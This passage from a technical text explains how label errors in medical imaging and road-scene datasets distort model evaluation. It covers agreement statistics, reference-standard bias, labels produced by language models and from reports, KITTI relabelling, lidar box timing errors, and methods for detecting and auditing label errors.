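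Deslandes and colleagues consider several alternatives. An expert could label ultrasound images for a tool that reads ultrasound, which is simple but limits the tool to what that expert can see. A composite label could combine scans, surgery, tissue and symptoms, as doctors do when diagnosing, though these sources often conflict and many developers cannot get all of them. Developers could also check whether patients improved after treatment, but symptoms of endometriosis do not match the extent of the disease. For testing a diagnostic tool, the composite looks the most promising, as long as it leaves out the type of scan that the tool reads, because otherwise the test would partly compare the scan with itself.

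### Measuring agreement with kappa

Most imaging datasets depend on readers to label the images, so developers need to know how much those readers agree. For example, two radiologists might check the same 200 scans for collapsed lungs.

| | Reader B: collapse | Reader B: no collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: collapse | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Reader A: no collapse | 15 | 140 | 155 |
| Total | 45 | 155 | 200 |

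They agree on 170 scans, or 85%. But when most scans are normal, two people who guessed would often agree too. Each reader reported a collapse on 22.5% of scans. If they had picked those scans at random, both would have reported a collapse on 0.225², or 5.1%, and neither would have done so on 0.775², or 60.1%. Chance alone would produce 65.1% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers covered:

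> κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.850 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These cut-offs are conventions and do not show whether labels are good enough for a particular use.

Kappa also depends on how common the finding is. Suppose that, with another pair of readers, both report a collapsed lung on two scans, neither does on 168, and each reader alone reports one on 15. Their raw agreement is again 85%, but their kappa is only 0.04. Some statisticians treat this drop as a flaw and use an adjusted kappa that ignores how common the finding is, which gives both pairs 0.70. For a developer who needs examples of collapsed lungs, the low kappa is the more useful warning, because the second pair agreed on only two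 of the 32 scans that either reader flagged.

Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, in which six clinicians marked findings outside the lungs, such as fractures and medical devices, on 100 X-rays. Adjusted kappa was 0.87, which counts as almost perfect on the usual scale. Agreement on absent findings was 0.97, but agreement on positive findings averaged only 0.25. (For two readers, positive agreement is twice the number of shared positives divided by the total positives the two reported, so the first pair above scores 60/90, or 0.67, and the second 4/34, or 0.12.) Pehrson and colleagues concluded that the annotations were consistent and reliable, which is true of the negative labels, but the positive labels depended heavily on who made them.

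No version of kappa can detect a mistake that all the readers share. Two radiologists who overlook the same faint collapses can have a kappa of 1.

### Majority vote, adjudication and soft labels

Majority voting works well when a finding is fairly easy to see and most errors are slips that different readers make on different scans. If three readers are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. On hard cases, voting can make the labels less accurate. If each reader spots a certain kind of faint collapse only 40% of the time, a majority of three will spot it 35% of the time.

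Some methods weight the readers' votes. The Dawid–Skene model, for example, estimates how often each reader is wrong by comparing the readers' answers, and does not need the correct answer for any scan. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) warns that some of these methods can overstate accuracy when their assumptions are wrong. If two trainees tend to make the same mistake, the model may treat the specialist who disagrees with them as the unreliable reader. The paper also cites a study of breast-pathology AI in which the measured accuracy depended strongly on who sat on the panel.

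In adjudication, the readers discuss the cases they disagree on, or a senior colleague decides. This is the best choice for test data, and for any disagreement with a cause that someone can find, such as one reader overlooking a line or the two understanding the definition differently. Each discussion takes time, but only 30 of the 200 scans above would need one. Adjudicators should also see any CT scan or earlier X-ray, because looking at the same image again may only lead to the same argument. The most senior person may always win, so each reader should write down their reasons before the discussion starts.

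A soft label records how the experts' votes were split. If two of three readers see a collapse, the label is 0.67, and the training penalty is lowest when the model predicts 0.67. The model learns to give intermediate probabilities for images like those that divided the experts. Soft labels suit training images that really are ambiguous, where discussion among the readers would only produce false certainty. They are less useful for testing a triage tool, which has to flag each scan or leave it in the queue. With three readers they are also crude, because a label of 0.67 could mean that the image was difficult or that one reader was tired.

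Written rules can reduce the need for any of these methods. Delvaux, Elmaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Data annotation and its evaluation in artificial intelligence-based anatomy recognition*, discuss software that highlights nerves on ultrasound so that an anaesthetist can inject near them. If annotators mark only the areas they are certain of, the software will raise fewer false alarms but miss some nerves. If they mark every plausible area, it will miss fewer but leave the anaesthetist to choose among several candidates. Delvaux and colleagues have no trial showing which is better, but somebody has to choose before annotation starts, or each annotator will choose separately.

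Developers should keep every reader's vote, whichever labelling method they use, so that they can calculate a majority or a soft label later. If they keep only the majority label, they cannot recover the votes.

### How an imperfect reference distorts a score

Even a careful panel makes labelling mistakes, which affect the measured performance of any model tested against those labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

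| | Reference labels them ill | Reference labels them well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly well | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A perfect model flags exactly the 100 patients who are ill. It flags only 90 of the 135 whom the reference labels ill, so its sensitivity appears to be 67%. It also appears to raise ten false alarms, because the reference wrongly labels ten ill patients healthy. A second model that copies every mistake in the reference flags all 135 and nobody else. It scores 100% on both sensitivity and specificity, so a developer relying on these results would choose it over the perfect model, even though it misses ten ill patients and raises 45 false alarms.

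*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calls the measured sensitivity "apparent" and its difference from the true value "gold standard bias". This bias can be large even for ordinary models. In an example from *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% is tested against a reference with 90% for both. With 100 true cases in 1,000 and independent errors, the model's apparent sensitivity is only 50%.

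Rare conditions make the problem worse, because healthy people wrongly labelled as ill can outnumber the patients who are ill. If 2% of 10,000 patients have a collapsed lung, the reference in the table correctly labels 180 of them and wrongly labels 490 healthy people. A perfect model then appears to have a sensitivity of 27%. Adding more positive cases from the archive does not help if the developer selects them by the same labels, since most of them will also be healthy people.

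A developer who knows how often the reference is wrong can try to correct the result, as *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* discusses. If the model and the reference make their mistakes independently, the calculation for this example is:

> true sensitivity = (flagged and labelled ill − 0.05 × flagged) / (labelled ill − 0.05 × all patients)

The 0.05 is the share of healthy people whom the reference labels as ill. For the perfect model, this gives (90 − 5)/(135 − 50), or 100%, which is right. For the copying model it gives 151%, which is impossible, so the analyst can at least tell that the errors are not independent.

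A model that shares only some of the reference's errors is harder to detect. Suppose it misses the same ten ill patients as the reference and makes no other mistakes. Its true sensitivity is 90%, but the correction gives 101%, which most analysts would take for a perfect score with rounding error.

Having experts reread the scans independently is safer than correcting the results with algebra. If they reread the 135 scans labelled "ill" and remove the 45 with false labels, the perfect model's apparent sensitivity rises to 100%. They should also reread a random sample of the other 865, where about one scan in 87 shows a missed illness. Rereading only the scans on which the model and the labels disagree takes less work, but it cannot reveal errors that the two share, and it would select no scans for the copying model, which agrees with every label.

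### Labels mined from radiology reports

Labels that a program extracts from written reports may be wrong because the program misreads the text or because the report does not match the image. Studies cited in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* found that the ChestX-ray14 labels, which were extracted using keyword and grammar rules, were much less accurate than first reported.

Labels taken from radiology reports would sometimes conflict with the images even if the labelling program read every report correctly. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compared two groups of expert radiologists, one reading the reports of 1,000 chest X-ray studies and the other reading the images. In 194 studies, the report was labelled "abnormal" but the radiologists reading the images found nothing wrong.

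In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) examined why labels taken from X-ray images differ from labels taken from the written reports. Five radiologists labelled 500 X-ray studies from the images alone and took a majority vote, while another radiologist labelled the summaries of the original reports. Agreement between the two sets of labels, measured by kappa and averaged over eight categories, was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the team counted uncertain wording. The instructions caused some of the disagreement, because the report reader had to leave a general category blank whenever a more specific one applied. The team excluded collapsed lungs because they were too rare in this set.

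Other disagreements came from the way radiologists write reports. The panel saw an enlarged heart in 101 studies whose report label was negative. In intensive care, where patients have one X-ray after another, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. For fluid around the lungs, 65 studies had a positive report label but a negative panel vote. The radiologists who wrote those reports had earlier scans, so they could describe a small amount of remaining fluid that the panel did not notice or did not count. In some of these cases, the report was probably more accurate than the five experts' vote on the image.

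### Language models as annotators

Language models have made reading reports much more accurate. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) compared ways of labelling 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They measured accuracy by F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. A rule-based program scored 0.81, eight radiologists 0.92 and the best language models 0.98. The most accurate method, which scored 0.99, applied the rules first and sent only the reports they failed on to a language model. It took one hour, compared with 32 for the radiologists.

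This result is mildly circular. Fink and colleagues accepted the rule-based program's answer as the truth wherever it fitted the template, which was about 98% of all fields. The combined method passed those answers through unchanged, so they were bound to be scored as correct. The team checked 400 such fields against separate human readings and confirmed no errors by the program, which by the rule of three puts its error rate below 0.75%. The circularity therefore did little harm here, but it could do much more with free-text reports, where rules are less reliable.

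Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to check existing labels in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. Across 24,434 reports and 18 findings, GPT-5.4's labels matched 96.4% of the existing ones (kappa 0.884). Kappa was only 0.309 for enlarged lymph nodes, which matter in judging how far a lung cancer has spread. Radiologists reviewed 99 of the mismatched lymph node labels and agreed with GPT-5.4's label in 91. For mismatches on other findings, they agreed with it in 72 of 97.

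Many of the lymph-node disputes were about what the label meant. Some CT-RATE labels were positive although the report seemed to mention only small nodes, with no sign of disease. People were using this label in two senses, which the high average agreement had hidden, and discovering this may be more useful than the individual corrections. On 100 randomly chosen reports, agreement with the radiologists' labels improved modestly, from a kappa of 0.923 for the original labels to 0.951 for a majority vote of three language models. All of these comparisons used the report text, so a finding that the reporting radiologist overlooked would still be mislabelled.

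In *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues (2026) trained image models with such labels. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classify reports as "diseased" or "no disease". Compared with one radiologist's reading of 210 reports, it had a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 96.4%, close to those of the reference in the worked example. The best image model reached an AUC of 0.832, but GPT-4o had also labelled the test set. The score therefore measures how well it predicts GPT-4o's classification of a report, and the image model's accuracy at detecting disease could be higher or lower.

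Simulations indicate how large the error can be. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, tested a perfect diagnostic model against simulated labels with 10% of patients ill. When the labeller found every ill patient but had a specificity of 90%, the perfect model's sensitivity appeared to be about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but that would produce a sensitivity of 69%.) They found that label errors consistently made models look worse, because in their simulation the model and the labeller made mistakes independently. This would not hold for a model trained on labels from the same labeller.

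Someone has to look at an image to find out whether a label matches it. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) had 17 specialist radiologists check labels that language models had extracted from the reports of 1,000 chest X-rays. Three radiologists viewed each image. In 619 cases, at least two of the three did not fully accept the labels. This does not mean that 62% of the labels were wrong, because "agree mostly" counted as less than full acceptance, and one missing finding was enough for a radiologist not to fully accept an image's labels.

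The final benchmark contains 200 X-rays, drawn from the 381 on which at least two radiologists fully agreed with the labels. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes many of the hard cases, so a model will probably score better on the benchmark than in a hospital. For collapsed lungs, agreement measured by kappa was 0.753, while a statistic less affected by the rarity of a condition gave 0.982 for the same readings. Both figures may overstate agreement, because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority that included that radiologist's own vote.

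The radiologists also saw the suggested labels before answering. Wei and colleagues argue that accuracy should not suffer, since three experts check each image, but all three saw the same suggestion and could have made the same mistake by accepting it. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* cites studies in which readers changed their decisions in response to a program's suggestions, including wrong ones. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), the apparent benefit of AI help for non-expert annotators depended strongly on which reference the researchers used to score them. Without a sound reference, researchers can mistake people's readiness to accept the program's errors for an improvement.

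### Billing codes

Hospitals translate diagnoses into standard codes for payment and statistics, usually from the World Health Organization's ICD-10 classification. The codes are already in the database, so within minutes a developer can find every patient with a code for collapsed lung. But the person who assigns the code works from the doctor's notes, which may be ambiguous or incomplete, and never sees the scan.

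Several research groups are trying to automate the coding itself. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 such studies and found that one (4.2%) reported multi-level checks of its labels. The review's quality scores imply that 11 others used labels that experts had reviewed, which the scoring system ranks above multi-level checks, while 11 used labels that were automatic or only partly verified and one did not report label quality. So about half the studies tested their programs against codes that nobody had fully checked. Even expert review shows only that a code matches the notes.

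### A labelling protocol

Readers can judge a study's labels only if the researchers describe how they made them. Abedi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Real-Time Monitoring of Cardiovascular Conditions With Wearable Devices*, reviewed 19 studies of heart monitoring. In some, cardiologists labelled the data, but those studies gave no details of the procedure, such as how far the cardiologists agreed.

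For the triage tool, suppose the test set has 613 X-rays, the size of Qure.ai's. Training can tolerate some wrong labels, so the developer should spend its money on the test set first. Three chest radiologists who had no part in building the tool read every X-ray. At two minutes per reading, that takes about 61 hours in total. Pehrson and colleagues found that overall agreement did not differ significantly between novices and experienced readers, but they had no independent ground truth to check the readings against, so their result only weakly supports hiring cheaper readers.

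Before the readers start, the developer writes down what counts as a collapsed lung. The definition has to cover awkward cases, such as a thin rim of air that remains after treatment, or a fold of skin that looks like the edge of a lung. It also needs a rule for "possible" collapses. The readers try the definition on 50 scans from outside the test set, discuss their disagreements and revise the wording, which then stays fixed.

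During the main reading, the radiologists do not see the tool's output, the original report or one another's answers. Each rereads about 60 of the scans at least three weeks later, the interval Pehrson and colleagues used, without knowing which are repeats. This adds about six hours. If a reader often contradicts their own earlier answers, the definition may be too vague or the images too poor, and adding readers will not fix either problem.

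The readers then adjudicate their disagreements, this time with any CT scans and earlier X-rays. They also look for shared mistakes by checking a random sample of the cases on which all three agreed, preferably from patients who had a CT scan. Software that detects likely label errors can help them choose further scans to check. If the readers cannot settle a case, they mark it as unresolved and keep it in the dataset.

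The published results should include the readers' qualifications, the definition, kappa with its margin of error, positive and negative agreement, and the number of adjudicated and unresolved cases. They should also give the tool's sensitivity separately for the collapses that all three radiologists saw and for those that needed adjudication. As with patients lying down, the tool can have good overall sensitivity but perform poorly on the hard cases, which radiologists are also likely to miss.

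## Labelling road scenes and finding the errors

A radiologist who labels an X-ray for a collapsed lung answers one question about the whole image, but an annotator labelling a street scene has to find every object and then name it, and there may be dozens. In road datasets, people the annotators missed are a bigger problem than disagreement between experts.

### Boxes on images and boxes on lidar points

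An annotator labels a camera image by drawing a tight rectangle around each object and picking a class such as "car", "pedestrian" or "cyclist". A lidar recording is a cloud of points, each showing where a laser pulse hit something, and the annotator fits a three-dimensional box around the points that belong to one object. The laser reaches only the sides that face the sensor, so annotators often have to assume a standard length for a car.

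Software that draws the boxes can use a vision-language model, which handles both images and text and can look for pedestrians when given only the word. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) describes training a smaller detector on these automatic labels, and lists missing objects, inaccurate boxes and wrong classes among the faults that such training must handle. Human annotators also make these errors.

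Engineers measure overlap to tell a misplaced box from a missing one. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. If a box of width *w* is shifted sideways by a distance *d*, its IoU with the correct box is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*), which drops below 0.5 once the shift exceeds a third of the width. That is 10 pixels for a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 50 pixels for a car 150 pixels wide, so a shift that barely changes the IoU of a car's box can push a pedestrian's below 0.5.

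### Relabelling KITTI with at least 11 votes per object

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled all or part of four public datasets. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs. The team paid for 5,000 hours of annotation, divided into small tasks. Three people in turn searched each image for one class at a time and put a point on every object that nobody had marked yet, including doubtful ones. Two people then drew or corrected a box around each point. At least 11 people, and more for ambiguous objects, then chose the object's class or answered "can't solve". The team kept the split of votes as a soft label, as some developers do with medical images. Experts removed duplicate boxes.

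On KITTI, the number of labelled objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. The increase was 40% on COCO, 8.6% on Pascal VOC and 5.1% on Cityscapes.

To check the new labels, experts searched 600 random KITTI images for every visible object. The original labels lacked 41.5% of these objects and the new ones lacked 11.6%. Reviewers judged that 594 of the 849 original boxes with no counterpart among the new ones marked real objects, which the new annotators had missed. Roughly 3.5% of class labels were clearly wrong in both versions.

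The 60% needs a caveat because KITTI's makers deliberately left objects unlabelled in regions they marked "don't care", whereas the new labels cover the whole image. Penquitt and colleagues therefore counted errors under several settings. They called an object missing if its new box's highest IoU with any original box was at most 0.1, and misplaced if it was between 0.1 and 0.5. They counted a class error if the IoU was above 0.7 but the classes differed.

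| Errors in KITTI's original labels | Whole image, all sizes | Outside "don't care" regions, all sizes | Whole image, at least 40 pixels high, at least 80% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 22,710 | 6,650 | 961 |
| Misplaced | 7,167 | 6,698 | 2,174 |
| Wrong class | 1,026 | 1,021 | 479 |

Under the strict setting in the last column, missing boxes equal only 2.4% of the original label count, and misplaced boxes are more than twice as common. Most of the other missing objects are small, hard to identify or in regions marked as ignored in KITTI.

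The relevant column depends on the use. Researchers comparing detectors can reasonably ignore distant cars. A team whose car has to brake for a child needs a lower size limit, because a child 30 metres from the camera considered earlier is only 33 pixels high, and the strict setting would not count that child as missing.

### Why the scores collapsed

YOLOv8-L, a widely used detector that the team had trained on KITTI's original labels, had an average precision of 74.7 when tested against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. The scores of two other detectors trained on the original labels also fell, from 78.5 to 27.3 and from 65.3 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and had no training on KITTI's labels, improved from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because many detections counted as false alarms under the original labels were real objects that the new labels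 included.

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that detector rankings stay largely stable. This is a fair conclusion for COCO and Pascal VOC, where detectors mostly kept their places or swapped with a neighbour. On KITTI, however, Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first, so a team's choice of detector could depend on which labels it used.

YOLOv8-L's average precision on large objects also fell, from 77.5 to 41.9, which missing labels for small objects cannot explain. KITTI had no explicit labelling policy, so the team wrote its own after studying the existing labels. The two sets of labels probably differ in what belongs to each class and where a box should end. For example, the number of "person sitting" labels rose from 222 to 1,030, and this class, though rare, counts for a seventh of the average. The scores therefore do not show that YOLOv8-L misses two-thirds of the objects it should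 detect.

Retraining supports this explanation. When the team trained YOLOv8-L on the new labels, its average precision rose by 27.5 points measured against those labels and fell by 43.4 points against the old ones. Each version of the model had learned its own annotators' conventions. A high KITTI score therefore depends partly on finding objects and partly on following KITTI's labelling rules, and an assessor should ask for those rules before relying on the score.

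### Cars that move during a lidar sweep

Boxes drawn around lidar points can be in the wrong place even when they fit the points perfectly. A typical rotating lidar takes 0.1 seconds to sweep its surroundings, but a dataset usually gives a single time for all the boxes in that sweep. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) moves 3 metres during the sweep. If an annotator fits its box to points recorded 30 milliseconds after the stated time, the box is 0.9 metres too far forward.

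In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in ten sequences from each of three datasets: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private dataset owned by the truck maker Traton. They estimated each vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, shifted every lidar point to where it would have been at the stated time, and fitted the boxes again. The corrected boxes contained 18% to 30% more of the shifted points than the originals.

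The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors lay mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, which is the pattern a timing mistake would produce. They were no smaller for nearby vehicles, which matter most for braking. The boxes tended to be too far forward in Argoverse 2 and too far back in the other two datasets.

The team chose the ten Argoverse 2 sequences with the fastest traffic, so those scenes, at least, were not typical. It also left out anything moving slower than 3 metres per second. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres during a sweep, so the fault hardly affects most pedestrian labels.

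To estimate how label errors affect test scores, Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors to Argoverse 2's test labels, about as large as those they had measured. The average precision of a detector called VoxelNeXt fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop of about twice its lead over the previous best method. The estimate is rough because they treated the existing labels as perfect and applied errors measured in fast traffic to the whole test set.

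The real errors may also be harder to notice than the random ones. If the training boxes are a metre too far forward, the detector learns to put them there. If the test labels have the same shift, the detector still scores well, even though the car's estimate of its distance from the vehicle ahead is wrong.

### How programs look for label errors

Checking every label takes nearly as much work as making it, so researchers have written programs that pick out labels that may be wrong for people to review. Most of these programs compare the labels with a model's predictions.

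Confident learning was designed for datasets in which each image has one label. A model estimates the probability of each class for examples it was not trained on, and the program averages each class's probability over the examples with that label. If examples labelled "cyclist" have an average cyclist probability of 0.70, the program flags an example labelled "pedestrian" whose cyclist probability is 0.75. Because each class has its own average, the threshold is lower for classes on which the model is usually unsure. But the method only checks existing labels, so by itself it cannot find a pedestrian nobody marked. It detects wrong classes, which are the rarest error in KITTI.

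Loss inspection calculates the training penalty for each object and lists the largest first. If the detector gives a box labelled "pedestrian" a 0.02 probability of being a pedestrian, the penalty is high, at 3.9. The penalty is also high where the detector finds a person but the labels show only background, so this method can reveal missing boxes.

A simpler method is to take all the detections that match no label and rank them by confidence, highest first. ObjectLab moves detections from images with poor labels up the list, while MetaDetect trains a second model to judge whether each detection is correct.

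### 34,000 reviews and 12,000 errors left

Penquitt and colleagues tested these methods, except confident learning, on the real errors they had found. KITTI had 30,903 of these across the whole image. The table gives approximate numbers of reviews and errors for each method, calculated from its precision and recall.

| Method | Boxes to review | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by confidence | 34,000 | 19,200 | 11,700 |
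| ObjectLab | 25,200 | 10,400 | 20,500 |
| Loss inspection | 36,000 | 7,700 | 23,200 |
| MetaDetect | 9,600 | 4,900 | 26,000 |
| Every unmatched detection | 1,700,000 | 30,900 | almost none |

The simplest ranking gave the best balance of precision (57%) and recall (62%). On KITTI, the team averaged about 18 seconds per review of 11 votes, so the 34,000 reviews needed for this ranking would take about 174 hours. Reviewing every unmatched detection would take almost 9,000 hours, more than the team spent relabelling all four datasets.

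Even the 174-hour figure is optimistic, because the researchers picked each method's cut-off using the known errors. A team cleaning a new dataset would have to guess where to stop. KITTI also has unusually many errors to find. On Cityscapes, ranking by confidence had a precision of 28% and a recall of 44%.

The best method depends on which errors matter. Under the strict setting, which covers only large and clear errors, MetaDetect would find about 1,700 of KITTI's 3,614 errors in 4,800 reviews. Ranking by confidence would need 8,600 reviews to find about as many.

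The choice of detector probably matters more than the choice of method. On KITTI, Grounding DINO's unmatched detections covered nearly every label error. Those from Cascade R-CNN, which was trained on KITTI's own labels, covered only 62%, and ranking the detections cannot recover the errors they miss. A team should therefore include at least one detector that has not learned from the labels it is checking.

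### Why artificial errors flatter these methods

Earlier tests mostly used errors that researchers had added themselves. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such errors. Their program randomly deleted some labels, changed the class of others and added boxes where there was nothing. The model learned to find these errors from the image, the altered labels and another model's predictions. It also identified real errors, and the team published 459 from Cityscapes. But random deletion is as likely to remove a pedestrian in full view as one behind a van, whereas human annotators mostly overlook small, hidden or crowded objects, which are also the hardest for detectors to find.

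Artificial tests also usually contain too many errors. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz, 2025) used a detector to find suspicious labels and a vision-language model to judge them. In a KITTI test set with about 30% of the labels deliberately spoiled, its best version found 92% of the errors with a precision of 94%, which means it wrongly flagged about 2.5% of good labels. If only 2% of labels were wrong and the tool found errors and wrongly flagged good labels at the same rates, its precision would be 43%, for the same reason that a triage tool's precision falls in an ordinary hospital. On KITTI's unaltered labels, 39 of the 71 boxes it flagged were real errors, a precision of 55%. Most of those 39 were boxes around objects completely hidden from the camera.

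Vision-language models could still make reviews much cheaper. Without special training, GPT-4.1 recognised 95% of the wrong classes that Vasa and colleagues showed it but only 59% of the misplaced boxes. Training on examples with written explanations raised a small Llama model's score on misplaced boxes from 14% to 90%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may need less special training. But even a better model cannot catch errors that are never sent to it. Vasa and colleagues acknowledge that if annotators consistently repeat a mistake, the detector may learn it and fail to flag it.

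Medical researchers also test label cleaning on artificial errors. *Reliability-enhanced data cleaning in biomedical machine learning using inductive conformal prediction* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a small set of trusted examples to judge how well each label fits its data. The method replaces a label if another fits better and removes examples that no label fits. In one breast-cancer task, accuracy rose from 35% to 61%. The researchers had scrambled the labels themselves, so the gain shows that the method can undo random damage, but it provides little evidence that the method can correct the errors of doctors who all overlook the same faint sign. A small trusted set would still be useful for a road dataset, because engineers can use it to check both the labels and any program meant to clean them.

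### Corrections that add errors

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* tested both finding and correcting errors in the pedestrian labels of the KITTI dataset. Its framework, REC√D (pronounced "rechecked"), sends bounding boxes flagged as possible errors to several people, who answer short questions about them.

The paper's finding that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate comes from 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels. Careful relabelling revealed 97 missing pedestrians and 109 misplaced boxes, counting only clear cases at least 25 pixels high outside the "don't care" regions. These 206 errors, over half of them misplaced boxes, are 18.7% of the total of 1,102. The 18% figure depends on the minimum size, since the share falls to 12.6% with a minimum height of 40 pixels. With no restrictions, the share is 49%.

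The search missed many errors. Counting the "don't care" regions, there were 330 clear errors at least 25 pixels high. One detector's boxes covered 186 of them, so 44% would have gone undetected however carefully people reviewed the list. A second detector's boxes covered 260. Up to 66% of errors went undetected when the researchers included smaller pedestrians.

The paper concludes that poor correction adds more label errors than it removes. In the quickest check, 11 people judged whether a box contained a pedestrian, taking 38 seconds per box in total, and this introduced several hundred new errors. In a more careful version, people judged separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and disputed boxes received extra votes. This took 78 seconds per box and introduced far fewer errors.

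Some of the damage is due to chance. Suppose a box needs 80% of the votes to count as a pedestrian, and 90% of all annotators would call it one. If 11 annotators vote, the box needs nine yes votes and has about a 9% chance of getting eight or fewer. Over 2,000 such boxes, the vote would wrongly reject about 180. A team should therefore test its correction process on labels it already knows to be right and count how many the process wrongly changes.

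### Do large models tolerate wrong labels?

During training, a large model with enough data can partly average out labelling errors, provided that the errors are random. People often use this to argue against spending money on labels.

If annotators mark a share *q* of the pedestrians of some type, the average training penalty is lowest when the model gives such pedestrians a probability of *q*. If they miss 10% of all pedestrians at random, the model learns to output about 0.9, and a detector that reports anything above 0.5 still reports them all. If they miss 60% of the people half hidden behind parked cars, the model learns to output 0.4 for that group, and the detector does not report them. More data with the same fault only brings the output closer to 0.4. A larger model may even do worse, because it is better at distinguishing half-hidden people from other pedestrians and so learns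 the annotators' error rate for them more exactly.

Experiments fit this distinction. Vasa and colleagues trained a detector on a dataset with about 15% of its labels randomly corrupted. Its predictions still conflicted with 86% of the errors they had put in the test labels, so it had evidently not just memorised the noise. Penquitt and colleagues tested the effect of training on new labels, using those new labels to score the results. On Cityscapes, where relabelling changed fairly little, three detectors improved by only 0.4 to 1.5 points. On KITTI, where the old and new labels followed different rules, the improvement was 27.5 to 34.1 points.

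There are also limits to how well models tolerate random errors. Penquitt and colleagues noted in 2025 that slightly misplaced boxes may do little harm, but that missing objects and wrong classes can seriously disrupt training, and that larger models are more likely to memorise wrong labels. Co-teaching is one training method that tries to prevent this memorisation. Two models train side by side, and each passes the other only the examples with a low penalty, on the assumption that a high penalty indicates a wrong label. A correctly labelled child in poor light can also have a high penalty, so engineers should check which examples the method leaves out.

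This tolerance does not extend to test labels, because a larger model cannot correct the labels it is scored against. When Vasa and colleagues corrupted about 30% of the test labels, the average precision of an unchanged detector fell from 38 to 22. Much smaller error rates matter in a safety test. If a team wants to show a miss rate below 1% on 300 labelled pedestrians, but 2% of those labels are boxes around signposts, a perfect detector will appear to miss six people.

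Engineers can examine those six apparent misses and remove the bad labels. But errors that the detector shares, like the unlabelled pedestrian behind the van, don't show up as misses, so engineers also need to search the test set for errors without relying on the detector.

### A label audit

An assessor can estimate a dataset's error rate by having annotators who had no part in the original work relabel a random sample of objects, with an expert deciding which label is right wherever the two versions differ. For a sample of 600 objects, at the speeds recorded on KITTI, having two people draw each box and 11 vote on its class would take about five and a half hours in total.

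The annotators should not see the original class, because people tend to accept a suggestion. Penquitt and colleagues found that the suggested class for kitchen objects in COCO received 90% of the votes when annotators could see it and 73% when they could not. They found no such bias on KITTI, but hiding the class is an easy precaution in a sample this small.

If the audit finds 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 12/600, or 2.0%. The Wilson interval, which works better than a simple margin of error when the rate is close to zero, gives the range of plausible values:

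> [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.02, *n* = 600 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 1.1% to 3.5%. If the dataset requirement allows at most 3% of labels to be wrong, this audit has not shown that the dataset meets it. An audit of 1,150 labels with 23 errors, the same rate, would just do so. (If there were no errors in 600, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.5%.)

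The formula assumes independent labels, so, as with video frames, the sample should be spread over many drives.

A sample of labels cannot reveal missing objects, because an object without a label cannot be in the sample. To find these objects, the auditors have to choose images at random and search each one from scratch, as the experts did with 600 KITTI images. They report the result separately, as the share of visible pedestrians who have no box.

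The overall error rate can also be low when the rate is high in a group where errors are dangerous. Suppose 30 of the 600 labels are of people partly hidden behind vehicles, and six of the 12 errors are among them. The error rate for that group is 20%, with an interval from about 10% to 37%. If mislabelling these people could contribute to a hazard, the team should audit a larger sample of labels from that group.

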